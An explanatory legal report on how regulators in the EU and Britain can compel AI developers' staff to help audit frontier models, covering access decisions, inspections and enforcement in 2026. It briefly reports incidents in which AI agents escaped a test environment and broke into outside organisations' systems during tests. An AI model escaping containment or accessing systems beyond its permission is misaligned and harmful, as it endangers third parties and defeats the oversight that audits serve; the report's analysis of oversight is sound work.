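# Compelled technical assistance and access in audits of AI systems

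## What an auditor needs from the developer's own staff

Compelled technical assistance is a legal duty on a company, or on the people who work for it, to help an official inspect the company's systems. This may mean operating equipment, producing or exporting data, or explaining what the official is looking at. Workplace inspectors, competition officials, tax officers and data protection regulators all rely on some version of this duty. Whether it can serve in an audit of a frontier AI model is much less settled. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. In an audit, outsiders examine whether the model, or the company's handling of it, meets a stated requirement.

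Suppose an official has a lawful right to examine an AI model and visits its developer to investigate a customer's complaint about something the model did in March. The company was running two versions of the model that month and has released several more since. The official does not know which version the customer used, where the relevant logs are, or how to start the model. Without help from the company's staff, the official may learn nothing, even if nobody refuses access.

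*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a case study of the technical guidance that OpenAI's chatbot gives on building surveillance systems, urges providers to disclose model versions and parameters in their public interfaces, because the current lack of disclosure makes replication difficult for outside researchers. An official on the developer's premises is better placed to get this information, but only if the staff provide it.

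In Case 85/87, a 1989 competition judgment available on BAILII, the Court of Justice reasoned that a right to enter business premises would serve no useful purpose if officials could ask only for files they could identify precisely beforehand. Being able to look around helps a good deal with filing cabinets, since an official can open a drawer and read, but it helps less with a computer system the official cannot operate. HMRC, the British tax authority, advises inspectors in *EM2807*, its manual page on support staff, to ask the person who operates an accounting system how it works. It also notes there that experienced staff can sometimes make up for badly chosen software. So even in bookkeeping, part of what a system does depends on what its staff know, and an inspector who took away only the software would miss that part.

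### What a developer holds

The central object is the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The model can't produce output until someone loads the weights onto suitable hardware with the right software. Training also leaves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The developer may keep versions with most safeguards removed, for use in tests. Other materials include the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text), the training data, and the tools staff use to monitor the model in use. Transcripts record the inputs, outputs and actions of single runs, and sometimes the model's reasoning. Test software runs and scores evaluations, which are tests of the model's behaviour or abilities.

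How a system's parts fit together matters as much as any one part. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that treat the integration of a system's parts as a core concern. They cite an earlier count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI addressed the model and only 3% the full system. They worry that a part can pass its own test and still fail in combination with others. An official with a perfect copy of the weights may therefore have the wrong thing if the fault lay in how the product passed requests between two models.

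*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists some three dozen kinds of information that an auditor might want to see, under six headings. The list is meant for private auditors whom companies admit by agreement, so it has no legal force. It is still a useful inventory, and its items can be sorted by whether they remain useful when separated from the people who use them, a distinction that matters for compulsion.

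| Heading in the inventory | Largely usable as documents or files | Useful mainly with help from staff |
|---|---|---|
| System access | Very little; weights can be copied but do nothing by themselves | Querying the model, deployed and low-safeguard versions, fine-tuning, the model's internal activity, routing between models |
| System information | System prompts, design and training documentation, past evaluation results | Monitoring dashboards, system logs, checkpoint histories, records of computing use |
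| Governance and process | Board minutes, internal reports, organisation charts, decision logs, signed management statements | Interviews with staff, process owners and executives; casual conversations |
| Operational and contextual | Emails and message threads on safety events | Walkthroughs of a workflow, attendance at meetings |
| External feedback | User complaints, correspondence with outside researchers | Little |
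| Public information | Published model documentation, regulatory filings, papers | Little |

The headings come from Brundage and colleagues, but the split into two columns is a judgement, and several items could move. Anyone can copy a log file, but its field names and error codes may mean something only to the engineers who chose them, and it won't show which events they decided not to record. A table of evaluation results is also a document, but a low score in it may reflect either a weak model or a badly set up test, so the inventory includes the prompts, scoring rules and logs of outputs along with the results.

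Auditors depend on the developer's staff most clearly when they need a version of the model with few safeguards. An auditor who tests only the public version may be measuring its refusals rather than its capabilities. To find the upper bound of what the model could do if its safeguards failed, the auditor needs a version without them. An outsider can't get that version by reading documents, so the developer's staff have to find or make it, then confirm that it is otherwise the same model.

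*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides audit material into structural information such as organisation charts, procedural information such as control designs, operational information such as incident records and staff interviews, and technical information such as logs and codebases. Reliance on insiders grows roughly in that order, as do the security risk and, by the paper's account, the quality of the assurance. The paper adds that audits of the model itself need scarce AI safety specialists. A regulator may employ few of them, so it may have to rely on the developer's specialists where independence matters most.

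### Four things a law may compel

A law may require a company to hand over material that already exists. It may also require the company to give officials access to a system, or to operate the system for them, including in ways that generate new data. It may require the company or its staff to provide explanations. Statutes often treat these as separate powers, so a power to demand existing material does not necessarily include the others.

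Under *EM2809*, another page of the HMRC manual, inspectors may examine and copy relevant documents that a business keeps on its computer, but they may not demand access to the computer. They must ask the person whom the management has authorised to operate it to bring up the data. A frontier developer might like this arrangement, since the weights would stay where they are and no official would hold a password. However, the official would see only what the operator chooses, or knows how, to bring up.

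*Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining AI systems from partial information, points to a gap in Article 74(12) of the EU's AI Act. The provision entitles market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on sale, to the datasets a provider used to train and test a high-risk system. It does not normally entitle them to full access to the model, or to run new data through it and check its responses. The proposed method works around this by using outputs that observers have already recorded. It therefore cannot show how a model would behave in situations that have not come up, which is often what an auditor of a frontier model cares about most.

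Under section 146 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the British data protection regulator can serve an assessment notice that requires an organisation to supply copies of documents and, separately, an explanation of them. The regulator can also require the organisation to make people available for interview, but only up to the number "who are willing to be interviewed". An organisation might therefore be legally required to copy a database while the one engineer who understands it declines to talk, and someone else would have to explain it, probably less well.

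An official may have powers that a statute does not list. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the powers of EU authorities as full access to documentation and datasets, access to source code under certain conditions, unannounced inspections, entry to premises, and taking product samples apart. A developer's lawyer will argue that each power is listed because the others do not include it. But drafters also list things out of caution, and some statutes end with a catch-all. The British workplace safety law described below gives inspectors any other power that is necessary for their purpose. How far such a clause extends has to be argued in each case, which is little help to an official who needs the model running that afternoon.

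Even when a developer only has to hand material over, the material must also still exist and the recipient must be able to use it. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, quotes a list by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution of what many American agencies lack. The list has separate entries for the authority to make companies retain data, code and models, the authority to subpoena them, and the technical ability to audit the systems. An agency gets nothing by subpoenaing a checkpoint that has been deleted, and little from a checkpoint that nobody in its office can run.

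Another firm may also hold the knowledge an auditor needs. HMRC's *CH218400* allows only specially authorised officers to check the operation of a computer, and it treats help as voluntary when officers approach computer manufacturers and software houses as third parties. If a developer rents its machines or buys its monitoring software, an audit power with similar limits could not compel those suppliers to help.

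### Where the assistance duty comes from

The combination of operating, exporting and explaining grew up piecemeal in three fields of inspection, none of them concerned with AI.

Competition law provided an early form of compelled assistance. The EEC Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962) empowered European Commission officials to enter premises, examine business records, take copies and ask for "oral explanations on the spot". A separate article covered written requests for information. The power to ask for oral explanations was the weakest of these, because the regulation set no fine for a misleading oral answer. It did set fines for producing incomplete records, refusing to submit to an investigation that the Commission had ordered by decision, and replying incorrectly to written requests.

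British workplace safety law later went a good deal further than the competition rules of 1962. Under section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector can require any person who probably has relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The inspector can also require any person to provide necessary "facilities and assistance" with matters under that person's control or responsibility. To generate new evidence, an inspector may have an article that seems dangerous taken apart or put through a process or test, after consulting suitable people about the dangers of doing so. HSE's *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers*, the workplace safety regulator's guide to enforcement, describes these powers as "wide-ranging". Unlike the 1962 rules, they apply directly to individuals, so an inspector can turn to the fitter who maintains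 the machine without going through the firm.

Data protection law extended inspection powers to computers. Under Schedule 4 to the *Data Protection Act 1984*, a judge could issue a warrant for officials to "inspect, examine, operate and test any data equipment" on the premises, so officials operated the equipment themselves. Section 41A of the *Data Protection Act 1998*, which took effect in April 2010, instead let the regulator serve notices requiring an organisation to direct it to documents and help it view information. The section covered government departments and other bodies designated by a minister. The 2018 statute extended these notices to any organisation that controls or processes personal data, and it lets officials watch the processing as it happens.

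The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024) sets out what a company's staff may have to do during a competition inspection. They may have to explain how the company and its IT environment are organised, run specific commands to gather information, and support the inspectors with administrator rights. They may also have to block user accounts, disconnect running computers from the network, or remove drives. On request, the company must show how its employees carried out the instructions, for example by supplying log files. The note is for information and is not a binding interpretation of the law, but it is about as close as existing practice comes to what an AI auditor would want.

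Every task on the Commission's list involves finding, copying or protecting records that the company already has. But an engineer who runs an evaluation on a model creates a new record, and may need days of preparation to do it properly. The 1974 power to test a dangerous article is closer to this kind of work, though its drafters had machinery and chemicals in mind. The wording of each law determines whether a duty to run commands includes a duty to run experiments.

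### Skill and candour

If the duty is well worded and does extend that far, the official can require an engineer to be present, start the model and type what the official dictates. It is much harder to order the engineer to do it well. Getting the best performance out of a model takes judgement about prompts, tools and settings, and a half-hearted attempt yields a low score that looks just like a reassuring finding. An engineer can also run the requested test on the named version without mentioning that a more capable version is stored alongside it, and neither the engineer nor the company will have lied.

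Legislators have dealt with staff's reluctance to speak in different ways. The 1974 statute compels answers but makes them inadmissible in proceedings against the person who gives them, or against that person's spouse or civil partner. This removes one reason for silence, but staff may still stay silent out of loyalty to colleagues or fear for their jobs. The 2018 statute does not compel interviews and relies instead on volunteers, who may speak more freely but are self-selected.

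Relying on the developer's staff is difficult even when the developer agrees to help. Brundage and colleagues want the audited company to provide technical support with the auditing tools, but also want secure test environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests. Both demands are sensible, but they are in tension because the staff who know how to make the tests work are also the people who could interfere with them. Of the assurance levels they propose, only the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company, and they do not think that level is feasible yet.

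Compulsion can make a developer's staff attend and carry out tasks. The central question is whether it can also make them work skilfully and candidly, or at least reveal when they don't. A factory inspector who doubts a foreman's account of a machine guard can go and look at the guard, but an official watching an engineer run a frontier model can, at that moment, see very little except what the engineer has put on the screen.

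## European Union powers over models and over systems built on them

The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand very deep access to general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. A separate set of powers lets them enter a company's offices and question its staff, but these powers cover AI systems, which are the products built on models. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the trained model that writes its answers is a general-purpose model. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for all general-purpose models but only for some systems.

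Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes the Office's powers over models as three increasingly severe steps. The Office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92, and require the developer to change or withdraw it under Article 93. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The powers over systems come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The same amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems but, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, did not change the August date for models.

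| | General-purpose models (Articles 91 and 92, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755) | AI systems under Article 75(1) (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and information | Formal request, backed by fines | Simple request, which the company may decline, or a binding decision |
| Access to the technology | APIs, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure; all levels that employees have | Order to give access to the system, with no detail on how deep |
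| Explanations | Only as information requested under Article 91 | Order to the company to explain its system |
| Questions to staff | No express power | Oral or written questions during an inspection, with the answers recorded |
| Entry to premises | No express power | Business premises in the Union |
| Copying and sealing | No express power | Both, during an inspection |
| Retention of evidence | No express power | Order to keep data and documents |
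| Outside experts | May carry out the evaluation | May assist the AI Office |

### From documents to an evaluation

A request under Article 91 can cover technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on the model and other material relevant to compliance. It doesn't let officials run the model themselves. They need Article 92 for that, and they sometimes have to request information under Article 91 first.

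According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a page of its online guide to the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds. It may check whether the developer has complied with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts, typically prompts this second kind of evaluation, and the Office need not have asked for documents first. In both cases, it must consult the Board, on which the member states are represented.

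Before it asks for access, the Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing, safeguards and procedures. This is the closest Article 92 comes to providing for conversations with staff. But the article does not specify who must attend, and the fines it mentions are for failing to provide access, so a developer could send only lawyers and a policy director.

Article 92 places the duty to provide access on the company, acting through the people authorised to represent it, and does not address the engineer who knows how to start the model. If that engineer declines to help, the company may be in breach, but the official, unlike a British workplace inspector, cannot directly require the engineer to help.

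### What an access decision can contain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out in Article 2 how access works in practice. It first requires the Commission to specify, in its decision requesting access, the technical means, tools, components and conditions, along with a time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can handle in a given time). An evaluation may need thousands of runs, so without these minimums a developer could claim to have given access while providing a connection too slow for the evaluators to finish.

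Outsiders find it hard to be this specific. An official may be unable to tell, for example, which of two versions a customer used in March. If the decision names the wrong version, the provider can lawfully comply by supplying that version.

Article 2 next lists the kinds of access the Commission may ask for. One is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets evaluators send inputs to the model from their own software. The list also includes internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. With this last kind of access, evaluators could presumably stop an agent halfway through a task, look at what it has stored, change something and let it continue.

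The list ends with a benchmark, which lets the Commission ask for every level of access that the developer's own staff have, and possibly more. The Commission can therefore ask for whatever the safety team uses without knowing what the tools are called, which partly solves the problem of specificity. A developer that says some form of access is technically impossible would also have to explain why its own staff have it.

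However, the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. For example, if the Commission wants to know whether a model gives dangerous answers to ordinary users, the developer can reasonably ask why the Commission needs the weights.

A developer might also argue that the implementing regulation goes beyond the Act, because Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", but not weights or employee-level access. The Commission would reply that the quoted phrase is open-ended, that source code is only an example, and that Article 92 requires the Commission to settle the detailed arrangements. The Commission's argument is probably stronger, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

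Whatever form the access takes, the developer must ensure that it is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This may be the most useful sentence in the regulation. A limit on the number of queries would be a technical constraint, and so would a filter that blocks questions about malware when the evaluation concerns malware. A contract term forbidding certain tests would fall under "other". The sentence also supports a request for the version of the model with few safeguards that the developer keeps for its own tests. The argument is weaker if the developer has never made such a version, because the Commission would then be asking for new training and not just the removal of an obstacle.

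The next paragraph of Article 2 allows the Commission to require the developer to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that can read the evaluators' prompts can work out what they are looking for. It could then prepare its explanations, or adjust the model before the next round.

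But switching off logs has drawbacks. Developers log access to weights partly to catch thieves, and an evaluator's unlogged account is an attractive target. Logs also help settle disputes about what was run and on which version, so the Commission would need to keep its own reliable record. The measure also assumes that the evaluators operate the model themselves. If a company engineer types for them, the engineer will see what they run even with the logs off.

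Finally, Article 2 requires the developer to give access, without undue delay and within the deadline, to all elements of the model necessary for the evaluation. The developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons. Under another provision of the regulation, the Commission treats an inoperable or unusable document as never received. A developer that sends an unopenable log archive has therefore missed its deadline, although the Commission must tell it about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it.

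Independent experts may carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with the developer or another provider over at least the previous twelve months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which leaves some room for people with experience of frontier models, many of whom gained it by working for the developers. The developer may object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the expert must have adequate security arrangements and keep information confidential.

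These rules specify in detail what the evaluators may access, but not whether anyone has to show them how it works.

### Inspecting systems

Article 75a, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, allows officials to conduct remote or on-site inspections. They may enter business premises, land or property in the Union, examine books and data on any medium, take copies, and seal premises or records for as long as the inspection requires. They may also ask the people under inspection, their representatives or their staff for oral or written explanations, and record the answers.

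While the member states were negotiating these powers, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared them to those in competition law. The two sets of powers are clearly similar, and both cover explanations on the spot. Article 75a also keeps some of the cautious wording of the old competition rules, since officials may "ask" staff for explanations. Whether an employee has to answer, and what happens if the answer could incriminate the company, depend on the law of interviews.

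The AI Office may also, without an inspection, order operators to provide access to their AI systems and explanations relating to them, and to retain the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. The Act uses "operator" for companies such as the provider or deployer of a system, not for the individual who runs the system, so an order to explain binds the company, which can choose who gives the explanation.

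For systems under the AI Office, the order for access partly closes the gap that *Rule of Thumb* found in Article 74(12), which normally does not give full access to the model. But Article 75a has no list like the one in the implementing regulation, and it does not settle whether "access" to a system includes running new inputs through it in bulk or accessing the underlying weights.

The Office can send a company a simple request for information, which the company may decline to answer, although any answer must be correct and not misleading. To require an answer, the Office must adopt a decision, which the company can challenge before the Court of Justice. The Office can use these powers before it opens a formal investigation. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an on-site inspection, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not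 review whether the investigation is necessary. A national authority may also carry out an inspection on the Office's behalf, in which case its officials use their powers under national law.

### When one product falls under both

Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, the AI Office alone supervises a system based on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The same-developer rule has exceptions, including systems related to products under certain EU safety laws and some systems used by police, border authorities, financial institutions and courts.

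If a developer trains a model and sells a chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 and inspect the chatbot under Article 75a. When an unconnected firm builds a recruitment tool on the same model, the Office keeps its powers over the model, but a national authority will usually supervise the tool. If that authority can't finish its work because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

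Most frontier developers sell products built on their own models, so both sets of powers should often apply to the same developer. The gaps in each set may still matter, because there are difficulties with combining them so that officials enter premises and question staff under Article 75a, then test the model under Article 92.

Officials carrying out an inspection under Article 75a must state its subject and purpose, and the inspection must serve the rules on systems. Recital 40 of the Omnibus puts off the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. For now, a general chatbot is mainly subject to the Act's prohibitions and to transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI. If officials inspecting whether a chatbot labels its images properly asked an engineer how the company tests its models for hacking ability, the engineer's lawyer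 would have some grounds to object that the question was outside the inspection's scope.

However, Article 75a allows officials to use what they collect for the purposes of "this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. If officials find a document about the model during an inspection with a genuine purpose, the Commission can argue from the text that it may use the document in a case about the model.

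According to Recital 33 of the Omnibus, where the new provisions specify a power for the AI Office, the Office may not avoid their conditions by relying on a related general power. For instance, it could not use a market surveillance authority's broader inspection powers to enter an office outside the Union. The recital concerns powers over systems, so it does not directly forbid combining an Article 75a inspection with an Article 92 evaluation. A developer would still cite it as a sign that lawmakers did not want the Office to use one power to avoid the limits on another.

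The limit to premises in the Union matters most for developers whose engineers and computers are elsewhere, but it applies only to the power of entry. Inspections may be remote, and the text sets no geographical limit on the power to question staff. An official in Brussels could therefore question an engineer in California by video, but might not be able to make the engineer answer.

### How far the gap is real

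Officials may question company staff during inspections under Article 75a, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives them the power to do so or to enter premises. Press accounts tend to merge the two sets of powers. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026), for example, reports that officials may question staff in an account of new powers over advanced models.

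Under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, Commission inspectors may enter a very large platform's premises, question staff, and require explanations of its organisation, IT system, algorithms and data handling. Under Article 72, the Commission may, without an inspection, order the platform to give access to its databases and algorithms, explain them, and retain documents. The orders in Article 75a of the AI Act follow Article 72 closely, but refer to "AI systems" instead of databases and algorithms.

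The model rules contain only a small part of this. Article 89 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to take "necessary actions" to monitor compliance by developers of general-purpose models. Article 72 of the Digital Services Act begins with nearly the same general power and then adds the orders for access, explanation and retention. A developer's lawyer would argue that the added orders show the general phrase does not include them. The Commission could reply that monitoring would be ineffective if developers did not have to explain anything.

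The developer's argument looks stronger for powers to enter premises and to compel staff to answer questions. EU law usually states such intrusive powers expressly, with safeguards. In 2026, the Omnibus added both powers for AI systems but left Article 92 unchanged.

It is less clear whether the developer must provide practical help with the technology. The access decision may set conditions, and the developer must remove technical *or other* constraints that materially impede the evaluation. If only three engineers know how to use an undocumented internal tool, evaluators with a password but no instructions are constrained in any ordinary sense of the word. The Commission could reasonably require, as a condition, that someone competent be available to get the model running and fix faults. It would be harder to read the same words as requiring the developer to help evaluators get the best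 performance out of the model, or to volunteer that a more capable version exists.

Written questions can fill part of the gap. Under Article 91, officials can ask how a test was set up, which versions were in use on a given date, and who approved a release. A company's written reply will be slower and more carefully drafted than an engineer's answer in person, and officials can't easily follow up on signs of hesitation. But the reply commits the company, which can be fined if the information is incorrect or misleading.

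The lack of a retention order is less obvious but may be as harmful. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation provides for one like that in Article 75a, which applies to systems. In urgent cases, the Commission may adopt interim measures against a developer before it opens proceedings, and it could try to use these to prevent the deletion of a checkpoint. But it would need a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, which would be hard to establish for a model it has not yet examined.

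The Digital Services Act provides a third set of powers, over very large online platforms and search engines. Where an AI system forms part of one, recital 32 of the Omnibus makes that Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point, without removing the AI Office's powers under the AI Act. Officials may use information obtained under one Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office therefore cannot freely use an explanation of an algorithm that a platform gave under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, even though the AI Office and the officials who obtained the explanation are both part of the Commission.

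### Enforcement since the summer of 2026

Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission dealt with developers over access by agreement. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered access. Anthropic had not given the Commission access to its Mythos model, and a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers started.

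Two sets of incidents that summer gave the Commission a more urgent reason to ask questions. OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials said on 31 July that they expected more information and would decide whether to follow up formally.

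The Commission sent its first formal requests in August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. This suggests a general survey of the industry more than an investigation of particular companies.

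The October requests were more pointed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Euronews, as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent its requests. In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the companies.

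Moving from voluntary documents to a formal request matters legally as well as diplomatically. To evaluate a model for compliance under Article 92, the Office must first find that the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Documents that a company volunteered may not count as such information. Sending formal requests therefore allows the Office to demand access later if the replies are insufficient.

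*L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, counts two requests to each company and dates the replies to 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. A company can answer these questions in writing without giving anyone access to a model.

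In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January 2027. The Commission itself said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings could lead to a fine, but it would not give the Commission any new means of obtaining evidence, because the European Commission's implementing regulation already lets it use its powers to request information and access before proceedings open.

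All the reported steps up to that point concern requests for information. None of these accounts mentions an access decision under Article 92 or an inspection under Article 75a, so they provide no evidence of how useful the employee-level access described above is in practice.

### Models still in testing

The incidents happened during tests, so it is disputed whether the AI Act applies to them. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing.

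Under Article 2(1), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, wherever they are based. The provision also mentions "putting into service", which can include a company's own use, but only for systems. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. On one reading, this exemption covers a developer that tests an unreleased model in California, even if the test goes badly wrong.

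The opposing argument rests on Article 55, which sets the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk. KultureGeek notes that these include assessing and reducing risks linked to the development of their models, documenting safety tests and reporting serious incidents. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the duty to assess and reduce risks began only at release, the reference to development would seem to have very little effect.

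The lawyers argue that "development" could refer to the changes developers make to a model after releasing it. The word would then still have a meaning, and the two provisions would not conflict. But the Act would not cover the period before release, when a new model's abilities are least understood.

Some facts could narrow the dispute. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it offers little protection if the model in a test was already on sale in Europe. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might rely on this exclusion if an agent broke into a real company, because the agent would have acted outside the laboratory. But the Act's definition of real-world testing is written for planned trials of a system, and an unintended escape does not fit it well.

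The implementing regulation's interim measures include preventing a general-purpose model from being made available on the market, which suggests that the Commission expects to act against some models before release. This is weak evidence, because an implementing regulation can't widen the scope of the Act, and the measure could also apply to a model already on the market that the developer wants to keep supplying.

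If the Commission wants to hold a company responsible for poor risk management, Article 55 gives it a reasonable basis for asking a developer that already sells models with systemic risk in Europe how it runs its tests. The October requests seem to be of this kind. The exemption is a more serious obstacle if the Commission wants to evaluate an unreleased model under Article 92, because it would be demanding access to a model that may not yet fall under the Act. If the lawyers are right, a developer could give the Commission full employee-level access to every model it sells in Europe and lawfully refuse access to a more capable one that only its own staff use.

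## Powers in Britain, Australia and the United States

Neither Britain nor Australia has a statute written for frontier models, but both have detailed assistance duties in laws on other subjects, such as online platforms, personal data and crime. Some of these laws go further than the EU's rules on models, because they bind individual engineers and let an official watch a test while it runs. But an official can use them on a frontier developer only when the matter falls within the statute's subject. By contrast, several new American laws and bills deal specifically with frontier models, but they leave most of the examining to auditors whom the developers hire.

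### Britain: online services

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* makes Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for overseeing how online services deal with illegal content and protect children. The table sets out Ofcom's main powers to get help from a company. The last two come from Schedule 12 to the Act, *OFCOM's powers of entry, inspection and audit*.

| Power | Who must help | With what | When Ofcom may use it |
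|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice (section 100) | Providers of regulated services and of some supporting services; for information alone, anyone who appears to have it | Obtaining or generating information; tests and demonstrations that Ofcom watches remotely | Whenever it needs the information for its online safety work |
| Skilled-person report (section 104) | The provider, its present and former staff and contractors, other internet services | All the help the expert reasonably requires | To examine a possible breach or the risk of one |
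| Interview (section 106) | Present and former officers and employees | Answers and explanations | During an investigation |
| Audit notice (Schedule 12, paragraph 4) | The provider | Finding documents, showing systems at work, running tests, explaining | To assess compliance or risk, on 28 days' notice |
| Warrant (Schedule 12, paragraph 7) | Anyone on the premises | Information, explanations, export of data, any reasonable assistance | On suspicion of a breach, if the provider has refused earlier demands, notice would defeat the purpose, or the matter is urgent |

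Section 100 deals expressly with records that do not exist until someone creates them. Many inspection laws do not make clear whether they cover such records. Ofcom might, for example, want to know how a chatbot answers a user who gives her age as thirteen and asks about self-harm. It could send the provider a notice describing the account and the prompts, and have an authorised person watch over a video link while the provider's staff ran them. The request must be proportionate to the use Ofcom will make of the result. The provider must get at least seven days' notice of any live viewing, which gives it time to rehearse.

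The duty in section 104 is the most unusual of the five. Ofcom appoints an outside expert, called a skilled person, or approves one the provider appoints. The provider pays the expert. Everyone who works or has worked for the provider must give the expert whatever help the expert's report reasonably requires. An evaluation firm acting as the skilled person could therefore require reasonable help from an engineer who has left for a competitor.

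Audits are less coercive than investigations. An audit notice can require the provider to run a specified test in front of officials and explain what they see, but it can require interviews only with people who are willing to talk. The same limit applies to assessment notices in British data protection law. To question an unwilling employee, Ofcom has to open an investigation and use section 106. It must then send the provider a copy of the interview notice, unless the person has left the company.

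A warrant allows Ofcom to arrive unannounced and use force, but it is not especially well suited to testing. An official may operate equipment only to put stored information into a form that can be taken away, but may also require anyone on the premises to give "any assistance" that is reasonable. Ofcom could argue that "any assistance" includes starting a model and putting new questions to it. The company would reply that the surrounding provisions concern only existing material. If Ofcom wants a test, it would do better to announce an ordinary inspection a week ahead, because paragraph 3 of the Schedule then expressly allows it to demand one.

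Schedule 12 applies only to premises in the United Kingdom. But under a warrant, officials can demand electronic information that staff can reach from those premises, which may include data on a computing cluster in Texas that an engineer in London can access from a laptop. Section 100 does not mention premises, so its information notice is probably the more useful power when the developer is based in California.

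In its *Volume 6 Illegal Harms Consultation*, Ofcom planned to issue information notices regularly from the start and to use skilled persons, entry and audits less often. Its final *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* has several pages on notices that require a test. In Mondaq's legal summary, *Ofcom Issues Final Guidance on Information Gathering Powers Under Online Safety Act*, the example of live inspection is a check on what a platform recommends to its users, particularly children, which is very different from measuring what a frontier model can do.

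Whether a developer falls under the Act depends on its product. As enacted, the Act covers services where users can come across one another's content, search services, and sites that publish pornography. Ofcom explained in an open letter of November 2024 that a generative AI tool is covered if users can share its output with other users on the service, or if it searches several websites to compose an answer. The big general chatbots do at least one of these things, so their developers probably provide a regulated service. If a company only sells other businesses access to its model, Ofcom can still require information from it, as it can from anyone who appears to have what it needs, but can demand live viewing only if the company's service counts as one that helps a platform operate. The Act's examples of such services include payments and advertising, so a model supplier could argue that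 its service does not count.

Subject matter is a firmer limit on Ofcom's powers. Ofcom could reasonably ask for a test of whether a chatbot writes terrorist instructions that its users share, but it would struggle to justify a test of whether the model deceives its evaluators, or of what an unreleased version can do to a bank's network.

### Britain: digital markets and personal data

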